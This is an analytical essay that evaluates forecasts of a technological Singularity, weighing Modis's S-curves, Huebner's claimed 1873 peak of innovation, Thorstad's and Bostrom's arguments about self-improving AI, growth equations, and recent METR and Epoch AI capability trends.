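| 30 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 64 | 60 |
| 70 | 128 | 113 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 130 | 8,192 | 891 |
| 160 | 65,536 | 985 |

Modis argues that Kurzweil's trends are in the early stage of an S-curve, when it closely resembles an exponential. For 60 years the two curves differ by at most 6 per cent, and few historical records are accurate enough to reveal that. If a forecaster trusted the exponential, the error would grow to a factor of two over the next 40 years and a factor of 66 over the next century.

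The same arithmetic is also a problem for Modis. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the S-curve would still be almost exactly 64 in year 60, so early data are very little help in estimating the ceiling. When Modis studied world population, he got a ceiling of about nine billion people from twentieth-century data, but one of 1,750 billion from data since the time of Christ, to be reached around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way.

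Modis therefore tried to estimate the ceiling from the knee. In 2006 he looked at world population, American oil production and Moore's law, judged where the growth of each had begun to seem explosive, and put the knee at between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling. From this he inferred that no trend at its knee had more than a hundredfold growth left. He estimated that if computing followed its trend until 2045, the most powerful computer ever built would perform fewer than 10²⁵ operations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more. But Modis had just shown that the position of a knee depends on the observer, which makes it a poor basis for estimating a ceiling. For Moore's law, he also had to assume the ceiling before he could work out how far below it the knee was.

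His estimate for Moore's law has since proved too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's Poulson processor of that year, which he cited as evidence for the S-curve, had about 3 billion transistors, which put his limit at about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The H100 is a larger chip of a different kind, but engineers often get past a limit by making such changes.

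Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that the whole chain remains exponential. The chain may be exponential, but a chain of S-curves can have almost any shape. If successive technologies level off at equal intervals, with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000, the chain grows exponentially. With limits of 10, 20 and 30 it grows linearly, and with limits of 10, 15 and 17.5 it approaches a ceiling.

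Modis thinks that such a ceiling always exists. On his account, the small S-curves fit inside a large one. Those near the middle of the large curve last longest, and later ones get shorter and shorter, so shrinking product lifetimes would be a sign of exhaustion. He applied this to Microsoft's Windows, where XP had lasted longest, and expected the series to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, had no successor for more than six years and so outlasted XP. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil has a law that determines what the next technology will do. Kurzweil admits that even the whole chain of S-curves must eventually level off, but he thinks the limit is too far away to matter before the Singularity.

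### Modis's test

Modis also used his milestones to make a testable forecast. He assumed that all of them are equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore inversely proportional to the time, so a milestone followed by another after 5 years must have introduced ten times as much change as one followed by another after 50.

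An exponential and a logistic curve (strictly, the bell-shaped curve of logistic growth per milestone) both fitted the past but gave completely different forecasts. The logistic version fitted slightly better, though Modis admitted that this was a weak argument. It is weaker still because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential fit.

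Kurzweil could object that Modis's exponential is steeper than his own, since it rises with each milestone instead of each year and reaches infinity around 2022. The last column therefore uses Kurzweil's claim that the rate of change doubles every decade. It starts from Modis's dates for the last two milestones, 1950 and 1995, and assumes each new milestone requires as much total progress as the one before.

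| Milestone after the Internet | Modis's logistic fit | Modis's exponential fit | Rate doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2005 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2010 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2015 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2018 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2020 |

Under both kinds of acceleration, about five milestones should have appeared in the first two decades of the century, each as important as the Internet or the combination of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, but Modis found none. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he considered only the three expected by 2018 and took their absence as confirmation that there was no need for a Singularity. Modis (2022) still expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

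Modis later changed his mind about the first milestone he had forecast. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023. That is ten years earlier than he had forecast with his logistic curve, but one milestone in 2023 is still far fewer than five by 2021. He now expects the next one around 2050. The new milestone also includes social media, which partly follows the suggestion of the woman who recommended Facebook.

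The rest of the list has changed too, and now has 14 milestones, all from human history. It moves the taming of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, and so from well after the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to long before it. Modis reports that a logistic curve fits the new list very closely, with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.98. But eight of the thirteen values he fitted are at most 3 per cent of the largest, so the other five largely determine that figure, and a curve with three adjustable constants can easily come close to five points. The values also don't show the predicted slowdown, since the 28 years between the Internet and AI are the shortest gap on the list.

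Another judge could easily have filled the five missing places with the smartphone, gene editing with CRISPR, deep learning, mRNA vaccines and ChatGPT, which all appeared or matured between 2007 and 2022. These may seem less important than the printing press, either because they are or because nobody has yet had 500 years to see their consequences. Modis defines a milestone's importance partly by how long it lasts before the next one, so nobody can yet know the importance of the latest. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate whose list both Modis and Kurzweil used, had also suggested two future milestones, one in which human activities devastate species and the environment and another in which humans disappear.

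### Forecasts that do not need the chart

The test counts against Kurzweil's claim that all technology accelerates at a steady exponential rate, but only if we accept Modis's choice of milestones. The objections to the chart itself do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. The line would end in the present whenever someone drew it, and a bias towards recent events could produce much the same line, so the chart cannot support a date for the Singularity or a promise that the acceleration will continue.

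Good's argument doesn't use such a chart, and his intelligence explosion could happen even if important inventions had been arriving at a constant rate since the Stone Age. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is also based mainly on computing power per dollar, which people can measure as it changes. Measured trends in the abilities of AI systems are better evidence, because the forecast is about those abilities.

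Modis's logistic curve applies to those trends as well, because no ability can grow without limit. But a ceiling prevents the Singularity only if it is low enough. If machines levelled off at ten times the ability of the best human engineers, their progress would follow an S-curve, but they would still far surpass people.

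## Huebner's claim that innovation peaked in 1873

Huebner, the Navy physicist, thought that technology had a low ceiling and that people had already come 85 per cent of the way to it. He told the journalist Robert Adler that advances kept arriving later than predicted, which made him wonder whether what technology could achieve was limited (Adler, 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*).

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, distinguishes two limits on innovation. The physical limit is set by the laws of physics, which rule out inventions such as a perpetual motion machine. The economic limit is the point beyond which people could still build new things, but none would be worth the cost. His example is a canal from the Pacific to the Atlantic across the continental United States, which engineers could dig but would never pay for itself. He expected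 people to reach the economic limit first, and he tried to estimate it from the history of invention.

Huebner's data came from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), in which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans list 8,583 important events. He used the 7,198 events after the Dark Ages, starting his count in 1453. He divided the number of events per year by world population to get a rate of innovation, which represents how much new technology the average person develops in a year.

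Huebner reasoned that if technology has no limit, each generation has more to build on, so the average person should become more and more productive and the rate of innovation should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, starting near zero at the dawn of civilization, peaking when people are halfway to the limit, and then falling towards zero without reaching it.

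Huebner found that the rate of innovation was highest in the decade around 1845 and fell through the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. He compared technology to a tree, arguing that people have found the trunk and most of the main branches, such as transport and energy, and are now filling in the twigs and leaves.

### How the formula works

For a population of constant size, Huebner's bell curve is

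r = (k/σ) · e^(−(t − μ)²/2σ²).

Here r is the rate of innovation in year t, μ is the year of the peak, σ is the width of the bell and k is a constant. Because world population has grown so much, he assumed that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, presumably because more people use up the available inventions sooner. He made σ proportional to a negative power of the population P, which turns the equation into

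r = k₁P^k₂ · e^(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²).

With P in billions, the best-fitting curve for the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 had k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832.

In 1873 the population was about 1.4 billion, and 1.4^0.3078 is about 1.11. Because 1873 is 41 years after 1832, the expression in square brackets is about 45.5. Its square times k₃ is 0.036, and e^(−0.036) is 0.965. The rate is therefore 15.11 × 1.11 × 0.965, or about 16 events a year per billion people. The same steps for 2024, with 8.1 billion people, give 15.11 × 1.90 × 0.099, or about 2.8. But multiplying each rate by that year's population gives about 23 events a year for both 1873 and 2024.

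| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.55 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 1950 | 2.55 | 13.1 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

So innovation peaked in 1873 only per person. The yearly total given by the formula kept rising until around 1980. Adler's report that innovation had fallen back to the rate of 1600 was true per person, but the world was producing about ten times as many innovations a year as it had in 1600. The date of 1873 is also imprecise, since the per-person curve stays within 3 per cent of its maximum from about 1845 to 1900.

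To find the economic limit, Huebner multiplied r by P for each year, past and future, and added up the results. With the population forecasts of the period, the sum is roughly 8,600 events, of which about 1,300 were still to come in 2004. He therefore concluded that technology had reached 85 per cent of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. In 1873, the supposed peak of innovation, it had reached only about 36 per cent.

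Huebner also calculated that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He called that year the "dark ages point". He told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, because a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reported that Huebner expected a technological dead end by mid-century, but the formula still gives 10 or 11 events in 2050.

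Even the yearly total counts against Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the rate would have grown more than 1,600-fold between 1873 and 1980, but Huebner's total did not double. The comparison is fair only if an average event on the list brought as much progress in 1980 as in 1873.

### Dividing by the world's population

Huebner needed to divide by population because he was asking how productive the average person is, but a falling rate per head is not evidence of a limit to technology. His exponential curve for technology without a limit doubles about once a century. If the number of innovations per year had also doubled between 1900 and 2000, the rate per head would have fallen by 47 per cent even without a limit, because world population grew 3.77-fold.

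Dividing by world population also matters because most of the world has contributed few of the inventions on such lists. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, find that over the last three centuries one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's people, have accounted for half of its innovations. If a country of 100 million produces ten innovations a year, while the rest of the world produces none and grows from one billion people to five billion, the world's annual rate falls from about 9 innovations per billion people to about 2, although nobody has become less inventive.

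*Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) summarized the claim as a decline in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That is quite different from innovation becoming harder for those who try. It might be better to divide the number of innovations by the "effective population", a term Cold Takes uses in *why it matters if ideas get harder to find* for people with the food, schooling and contacts that give them a decent chance of innovating.

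Dividing by the number of educated people might not help the optimists, however, because that number has probably grown faster than the population, so the rate per educated person may have fallen even more steeply. Huebner similarly argues that because average income rose 9.6-fold in the twentieth century, innovation has declined more relative to average income than relative to population. Average income is an odd divisor for a worldwide total, but dividing by total income, which grew about 36-fold, would make the decline steeper still. He has a good case that each innovation now takes more people and money. That doesn't necessarily mean a limit is near, because people can keep increasing both for a long time.

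Some evidence also suggests that poor countries don't fully explain the decline. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) divided the events in Bunch and Hellemans's book by the population of developed countries only, and the result still correlated with Huebner's index. The article also mentions an index by Gary (1993) that shows a roughly fivefold decline per head over a century. Population grew almost fourfold in that time, so the yearly total would have fallen by only about a fifth.

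### What gets into a history of technology

Huebner admitted that choosing important events is subjective, but argued that a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same criteria throughout. He compared using such a list to measuring an economy by counting its important products when nobody knows what they are worth.

A printed book has limited room. For the rate per head to stay level during the twentieth century, Bunch and Hellemans would have had to list about 96 events for 2000, compared with about 25 for 1900, and many more for it to rise exponentially. If they gave each recent decade about the same number of entries, the rate per head would fall as the population grew, regardless of how much people invented. A historian choosing from a thousand candidates for a decade is likely to be stricter than one choosing from fifty, although Bunch and Hellemans may have applied one standard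 throughout, as Huebner assumed.

Hindsight could distort the list in either direction. Recent events are easy to remember, so the list may include too many of them, which would hide some of the decline. Huebner points out that the book has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which he thinks are marginal improvements. These are about 4 per cent of the events his formula gives for those years. He argues that removing such entries would make the decline steeper. But historians also need time to recognize what was important. Buera and colleagues end their data in 1999 for this reason, although they wrote in 2026. Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004, so his last few years may be incomplete.

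Woodley's comparison gives the list some support. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Huebner's index correlates at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and at 0.853 with Gary's index, which is based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. These correlations make it unlikely that Bunch and Hellemans had peculiar tastes. But Murray and Asimov also had to fit history into a book, so the agreement does not remove the problem of limited space.

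Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Kurzweil's own chart combined fifteen lists of events, so it is open to a similar objection, but his criticism of the list is still valid. Eric Drexler, an engineer who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He conceded that some of these have grown exponentially and some have not. His measure would therefore undermine Kurzweil's claim about technology as a whole as well as Huebner's.

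John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, gave the most sympathetic of these replies. He expected a Singularity between 2040 and 2080, but he accepted Huebner's findings with a reservation. He argued that progress increasingly takes place "under the hood", where people do not see it. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but they contain very different technology, and computers now do much of the work of designing and building a car. Smart thought innovation might seem to slow because it was passing from people to machines.

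Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate, and that something chroniclers of technology do not notice "is probably a minor event". He may be right about each event, but many minor events can add up to a major one. Twenty successive chips, each twice as fast as the last, make computing a million times faster, yet a historian might reasonably mention only two of them. Even a careful count of events would therefore miss almost all of Kurzweil's best evidence for acceleration.

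Smart also suggested that innovation might level off because people's needs do. According to a MetaFilter post by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he thought that people who have enough of what technology provides become less interested in developing it and turn to personal growth. One reader replied that people will invent new needs. If Smart is right, the decline doesn't mean that inventions are running out. But Huebner could fairly answer that an invention nobody wants is not worth its cost, so satisfied needs would also be an economic limit.

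### Patents per American

Huebner's second data series doesn't rely on editors' selections or include poor countries. He divided the number of patents the US Patent Office issued to US residents each year from 1790 by the US population. This rate of invention peaked in 1916, 43 years after the world's rate of innovation. It then fell, with an upswing in the 1990s. Huebner thought the graph looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

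US patents per person recovered more than Huebner allowed for. Bailey reports that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. Smart checked newer figures and found that it had reached 95 per cent. Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* (2016) also describes the rate as increasing. By the mid-2010s, US residents were receiving roughly 140,000 patents a year, or about 440 per million people, which is above the top of the scale on Huebner's chart (400). The series no longer has a bell shape, so it is no longer evidence of a limit.

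Kurzweil's supporters should not claim patent counts as evidence either, because the number of patents depends on the law and on business habits as well as on inventiveness. A company may patent one device twenty times to block its rivals, or keep a valuable process secret and patent nothing. The Adam Smith Institute notes that patent law changed a great deal during the period. Patents per head had also seemed to level off long before Huebner wrote. *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise* describes a 1936 study by Sanders, done before the invention of the computer, that looked at a century of patents. Sanders found that the rate rose as the country industrialized and then stayed constant or even dropped.

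### A bell curve always has an end

Huebner's figure of 85 per cent depends on the shape of curve he chose. He assumed that the rate of innovation follows a bell curve, which has a finite area under it, and that population will not grow without end. Together, these assumptions make the total number of innovations finite. He could therefore use the data to estimate the limit, but not to test whether there is one.

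Other curves could describe the same decline without limiting the total number of innovations. If the yearly total stayed at its 2000 level of 36 forever, the rate per head would keep falling as long as population grew, just as Huebner observed. But the world would see 3,600 more innovations in the next century, nearly three times as many as his formula allows for the whole future. A few decades of data after the yearly total's peak in 1980 are not enough to distinguish a temporary dip from the falling side of a bell curve.

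Huebner's comparison with unlimited growth is unfair. He says that the bell-curve model, which has a limit, fits the data best, but he fitted the exponential curve for the level of technology to that model's output, and only up to 1873. Even so, the two curves stay close for a long time, and in 2004 the exponential is at about 90 per cent of the supposed limit and the bell-curve model at 85 per cent.

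For 2024, Huebner's formula gives slightly more innovations a year with a population of 7 billion than with 8.1 billion. A larger population might exhaust the available inventions sooner, but the formula uses only the population of the year in question, as if the 8.1 billion people of 2024 had been alive and inventing since the Middle Ages.

Huebner acknowledged unknown uncertainties in his data and said he did not intend to predict exact dates, but he gave no margin of error for the limit itself. Modis, who also believes in a ceiling, understood the importance of such margins. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) mentions a study in which he and Alain Debecker made 40,000 fits to measure the uncertainty of logistic curves. Modis told Adler that he agreed with Huebner about exponential growth but expected a long, slow decline that would bring as much change as had already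 happened. That would put technology at about 50 per cent of its eventual level, rather than Huebner's 85 per cent.

### Later counts of innovation

Buera and colleagues later tried to measure technology over long periods without relying on the same book. They used language models to search English Wikipedia for technological innovations and found 54,079, more than seven times as many as Huebner used. They report that innovations per head have risen greatly across the world over the long run. In the United States the rate has risen for two centuries, including the whole period in which Huebner found the world rate falling. But in Britain it has stagnated since the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France it fell after the Second World War.

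Wikipedia has no page limit, so this count avoids the main weakness of a printed history. But its volunteers may well write more about the gadgets of the 1990s than about those of the 1890s. Buera and colleagues compared their data with patents and found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries. That check compares countries, so it cannot show whether Wikipedia covers different centuries equally well. The results still make it hard to accept that innovation per head declined everywhere after 1873, and they suggest that leadership in invention moved from Europe to America.

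In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev look for acceleration instead of counting inventions. Their expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022), divides the last 40,000 years into four eras, based on hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, industry, and science and self-regulating systems. Each era has six phases, from the first appearance of a new way of producing things to the preparations for the next. They measure the rate of technological growth as the number of transitions between phases per unit of time.

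They find that this rate closely follows the hyperbola y = C/(t₀ − t), with an R² of 0.99. Here t is the date, C is a constant and t₀ is the date at which the equation has no value, which they put in the early twenty-second century, possibly 2106. They think acceleration will give way to a slowdown around then, rather than to exceptionally fast growth, partly because the world's population will be so old. Before that, they expect technology to speed up strongly after the 2030s, as ageing societies look for ways to cope.

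This contradicts Huebner's timing, since he thought the slowdown began in the nineteenth century. Their theory also offers another explanation for the impression that technology has slowed since the 1970s, which is that breakthroughs come in bursts with long periods of improvement between them. But the excellent fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a historian with a different theory would draw the boundaries elsewhere. Their theory holds that the phases take up roughly the same proportions of every era, and if each era is also much shorter than the one before, transitions arranged this way will accelerate rather smoothly.

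*The Innovation Paradox* (2023) places Huebner's paper at the start of a series of studies that find a decline in innovation. Several of the later studies measure how much research each advance requires, and so give stronger evidence for diminishing returns than his count of events does.

### If the limit is the human brain

Near the end of his paper, Huebner suggests that people may be approaching the limits of the human brain instead of the economic limit of technology. He writes that they receive far more information than they can process, so sending them more will not make them more innovative. He lists inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again: technologies that filter and rank information, improvements to the brain, a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence, and artificial intelligence. In his conclusion, he attributes the decline to one of the two limits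 without saying which.

This concession removes most of the paper's force against the Singularity. If brains are the limit, there may be many worthwhile inventions left that people cannot find but a more intelligent machine could. Good's argument begins with such a machine, which would be more valuable the harder it is for people to innovate. Vinge's routes to the Singularity include better brains as well as better computers, so Huebner's possible remedies look much like ways to bring the Singularity about.

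The economic limit is a more serious obstacle, because a machine would face it too. However intelligent the machine, an invention isn't worthwhile if it costs more than it returns. But costs depend on existing technology. Huebner's canal is uneconomic largely because digging it would take so much labour and machinery, and robots that could build more robots might dig it cheaply. Drexler similarly told Adler that no physical or economic obstacle prevented nanotechnology from manufacturing things atom by atom. He had no working factory of this kind, and some costs, such as land and energy, would remain. Still, an economic limit estimated from the work of human inventors need not hold once machines do the inventing.

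In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy writes that economic growth might almost stop within a century or two, because progress seems to be getting harder and population growth is slowing. But AI would counteract this slowdown if it became able to do everything that inventors and scientists do. Huebner's data end in 2003, so we can't use them to judge which effect would be stronger. But he accepted that an innovation counts whether a person or a machine produces it. Machines that invented much faster than people would steeply raise his rate of innovation, because he divides the number of innovations only by the number of people.

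## Whether self-improvement meets diminishing returns

A machine that took over research would face the problems that people had left unsolved, most of which would be hard. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives this as one of several reasons to doubt that self-improvement would accelerate. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow ever faster until they were as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The comparison comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the singularity hypothesis.

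A singularity would require an enormous growth in intelligence. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most believers in the singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and that the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

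### Why Thorstad expects progress to slow

Thorstad begins by arguing that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so believers need extraordinary evidence for it and must do more than show that it is possible. This standard is fair if intelligence has to rise by several factors of ten. But a machine only ten times as good at research as the best people would already make the future very hard to foresee.

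Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish get harder to catch as the easy ones are taken. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. That is true, but a more capable researcher can also solve problems that defeated others, so the speed of progress depends on how fast researchers improve as well as on how fast the problems get harder.

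Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, the steps that a machine cannot speed up limit how fast the whole algorithm can run. Producing hardware adds slower steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Nobody disputes that such limits exist, but Thorstad does not estimate how far above human ability they lie, which is also the question for Modis's S-curves.

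Finally, he argues that faster computers have led to surprisingly small improvements in performance. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the use of computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

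Whether self-improvement appears to meet diminishing returns depends on the units used to measure it. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a lead of 800 points, the ratio is about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points at regular intervals, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially, and neither number is the true measure of its intelligence. A loop of self-improvement depends instead on how much more research the better machine gets done.

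### Chalmers and Bostrom on growth

Chalmers argued in 2010 for what he called the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion to intelligence. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more able than itself, ability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each gain is only nine tenths of the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), there is no explosion, and ability never reaches 2.7 times its starting level.

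Chalmers needs the thesis to hold throughout the process of self-improvement, but Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports it with a single example. Chalmers wrote that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems small, but it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but none of them had his talent for this work. Both replies are good, but they leave open whether the thesis holds for the next few generations of machines, which is the period most people care about.

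The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a fuller argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the problem in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort applied to improving a machine, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In Bostrom's model, people supply a constant effort that doubles the machine's intelligence every 18 months. Once the machine can help, it adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, I. He also assumes recalcitrance equals 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent. If the machine starts by contributing as much as the people do, its intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

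Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. If engineers first reached human-level AI by copying a brain, they could then simplify the copy so that it ran faster. A machine could also absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware, and a programmer might find one decisive insight. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason why they should lead all the way to superintelligence. He points out that people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. He dismisses the decisive insight as a restatement of the hope for an explosion.

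The assumption that recalcitrance equals 1/I matters most, because without it the model yields only exponential growth. Bostrom defends it by citing Moore's law combined with advances in software, and argues that if capacity doubles at regular intervals under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that intelligence has not doubled along with transistors, and that the effort has been far from constant.

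### When growth accelerates

Economists can put the pond and the anglers into one equation:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. Economists often assume it is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

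With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI does the research, and better AI supplies proportionally more of it, L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises only if λ exceeds β. This is the family dx/dt = k·x^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β.

These examples assume that technology is growing at 10 per cent a year when AI takes over. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the growth rate reaches 20 per cent by the time technology has improved tenfold, and A becomes infinite after 33 years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the growth rate has dropped to 5 per cent after a tenfold improvement and keeps falling. The table gives the number of years each improvement takes from the start.

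| Improvement in A | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 17 | 23 | 33 |
| 100-fold | 25 | 46 | 99 |
| 1,000-fold | 29 | 69 | 231 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 33 | 138 | 2,070 |

Ideas get harder to find both when progress accelerates and when it slows. Thorstad's examples of drugs and crops are good evidence that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above zero. But an intelligence explosion is still possible if λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to added research effort, is larger than β.

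Thorstad's evidence on computer chips allows a rough comparison of λ and β. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who calculated in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times. Since growth was steady, L^λ must have risen as fast as A^β, which makes λ about five times as large as β. The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find therefore easily meets the growth condition, as long as research labour rises in proportion to transistors.

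This weakens one of Thorstad's answers to Bostrom. Setting recalcitrance at 1/I means assuming that β is zero. Correcting it with Bloom's figures makes β about a fifth of λ, so if λ is 1, p falls from 2 to 1.8 and the curve still reaches infinity. Thorstad says the figures show recalcitrance rising, but they show a rise only in the effort for each doubling, while Bostrom's equation uses the effort for each unit of improvement. The number of transistors that engineers added each year rose about three-million-fold while their effort rose eighteen-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

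Thorstad's answer then depends on his other point, that more transistors do not bring proportionally more intelligence. By Bloom's figures, the loop would slow if each doubling of transistors added less than about 14 per cent to the research machines supply. Nobody knows that percentage for chips, but economists have begun to estimate a similar quantity for AI software.

### Slow growth in the wider economy

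Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed American life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that nobody can repeat. He estimates that the part of productivity growth that comes from innovation has run at about a third of its 1920–1970 pace since 1970, apart from a brief recovery around the turn of the century. His argument resembles Huebner's but uses economic output instead of a list of events. Both arguments are based on research done by people, so they may not apply to machines that improve themselves.

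In 2021, Yale economist William Nordhaus devised tests for an economic singularity, based on whether computing can replace other inputs. If it easily can, businesses will spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, capital will take a growing share of income, and productivity growth will speed up. If it cannot, computing will become a cheap and minor input, and the economy will grow only as fast as the inputs that remain scarce. Nordhaus found that a few indicators were moving toward a singularity but most were not, and he concluded that it was not near.

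Nordhaus's data come from before ChatGPT, but a more recent poll also found little economic effect from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Machines could become much better at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at most paid work, in which case Nordhaus's tests would not detect an intelligence explosion until late in the process.

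### Trends in what AI systems can do

More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and it estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

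METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These results therefore cannot show whether the doubling has since sped up, slowed or continued at the same rate.

Progress may also slow even if new ideas do not become harder to find. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the January update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing budgets on this method. Raising that share from 1 to 50 per cent gives a company a one-time, fifty-fold increase in the computing it uses for reinforcement learning, on top of the growth in its budget.

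Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which suggests that progress sped up once and then held steady. A new method invented by people can cause a single increase in pace, but a loop of self-improvement should produce repeated acceleration.

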